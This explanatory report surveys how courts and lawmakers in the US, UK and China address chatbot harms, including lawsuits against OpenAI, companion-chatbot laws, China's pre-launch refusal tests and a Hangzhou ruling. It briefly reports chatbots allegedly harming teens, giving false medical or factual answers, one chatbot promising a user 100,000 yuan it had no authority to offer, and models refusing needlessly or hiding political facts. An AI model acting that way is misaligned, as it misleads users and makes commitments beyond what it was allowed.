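OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also told the Associated Press that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures don't refute the central allegation, because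 a small group of teenagers could be in serious danger even if most use ChatGPT for schoolwork.

The states' claims remain allegations, and the courts may never rule on them. Levy notes that Meta settled similar claims in August for $18 billion, in a deal that included new child-safety measures.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Some states have also passed laws that apply before anyone is hurt. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person.

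California adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

It is unclear whether California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots cover ChatGPT. California's definition includes systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and some people use ChatGPT this way. New York's definition is narrower and includes features such as asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Neither law requires accurate answers, so a chatbot that makes the required crisis referrals could comply with both while giving bad medical advice.

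### The United Kingdom

British ministers introduced the bill that became the Online Safety Act in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot in any of these cases:

- Users can share its output, or chatbots they have made, with other users.
- It searches more than one website or database.
- It can generate pornography, in which case it needs strong age checks.

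The Act therefore covers Grok's public replies on X and ChatGPT's web search. OpenAI evidently accepts that the Act covers at least part of its service, since it links to an explanation of how it complies. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person in private and neither searches the web nor produces pornography.

In February 2026, after Grok produced sexualized images, the government announced that it would close this gap. It proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Whether the Act covers an answer would then no longer depend on whether the chatbot searched the web.

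Services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use a service, it must also protect them from some lawful material, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows the recommended measures counts as having complied. A company that uses other methods must record how they meet its duties. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

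The Act does little about false but lawful answers to adults. An early version would have required the largest platforms to address some lawful content harmful to adults, but the government dropped that part in late 2022 after critics said it threatened free speech. The Act does make it a crime to send a knowingly false message with intent to cause non-trivial harm. A propagandist who used a chatbot to write such messages could be guilty, but a model that gets a drug dose wrong has no such knowledge or intent. Services must also deal with foreign interference, which can include state-backed disinformation, so a search chatbot that repeated Russian propaganda might raise an issue under the Act, though an innocent mistake would not.

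People in Britain can still sue for negligence or defamation under ordinary law, but the Act largely leaves OpenAI to decide how to handle the wrong answer the woman received about insulin.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, such as DeepSeek's chatbot. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. The measures hold the provider responsible as the producer of the content, whereas in the United States this responsibility is still disputed under Section 230. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

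The measures also require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", but this was softened because no current model could meet that standard.

A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Technical requirements from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, show what such an assessment involves:

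| Questions put to the model | Required result |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 from a general safety bank | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| At least 300 that it should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 that it should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The companies write their own question banks, which cover 31 listed risks, though officials also test models before launch. The limit on needless refusals is sensible because a filter that blocked everything would fail the tests. But like OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, these tests don't measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use.

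Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels on AI-generated content in many settings and hidden labels in file metadata. Social networks must check files for the hidden labels and tell users what they find.

The strongest objection to this system is that the state decides what counts as false. The measures ban "false and harmful information" alongside inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, and they require content to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot would probably break the rules if it accurately described the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, but would comply if it refused to discuss it. Passing the Chinese test is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is truthful about politics, and filters that block dangerous content can also hide facts from users.

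China's duty of accuracy can be a cover for censorship, but it also applies to politically harmless errors. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on one such error. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the company and lost. The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault. The company had displayed warnings and used standard techniques to improve accuracy, and the user hadn't shown any real loss. The court's reasoning closely resembles that of the Georgia court in Walters's case.

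### What test results and warnings can prove

Companies' internal records may decide many of these disputes. Quinn Emanuel expects records of how developers designed, trained and deployed their systems to be decisive as American cases move toward trial. Different records support different claims:

| Evidence | What it can help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General failure rate | The company knew that some users would get bad answers | Knowing that errors happen is not negligence in itself |
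| Ignored complaint about a specific falsehood | The company knew, or was reckless | The complaint must have reached the people responsible |
| Automatic flags on one user's messages | The company could have recognized that user's danger | Flags can be false alarms |
| Test of a safer design | The company had a practical alternative | The safer design may block useful answers |
| Warning to users | Users had reason to check | Many people trust the answer anyway |

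A state could tell a jury that OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol implies about a million disallowed mental health replies a day. OpenAI could answer that 99.98% of turns had no such problem and that the figure leaves out its later filters. It could also point out that it published the failure rate itself, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid the risk but also harder for the company to claim that it didn't know.

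Repeated flags on one account are usually more informative than an average across all users. If each flag had only a 10% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that 50 flags were all wrong would be about 0.5%. The errors may not be independent, since a filter could flag a novelist's drafts hundreds of times for the same mistaken reason. Still, that many flags would be a good reason for a person to review the account.

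California normally doesn't let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after a failure to prove negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from making repairs. But its courts do allow such evidence in strict product liability cases, so OpenAI's new safeguards for people in distress could help the families show that a safer design had already been possible.

This gives companies an incentive not to measure their chatbots' errors, because they would then have no damaging figures to hand over. The Georgia court's ruling weakens that incentive somewhat, since OpenAI's documented work on hallucinations helped it win. The British Act weakens the incentive more directly for the risks it covers, because a company that skips the required assessment breaks the law even if nobody is hurt.
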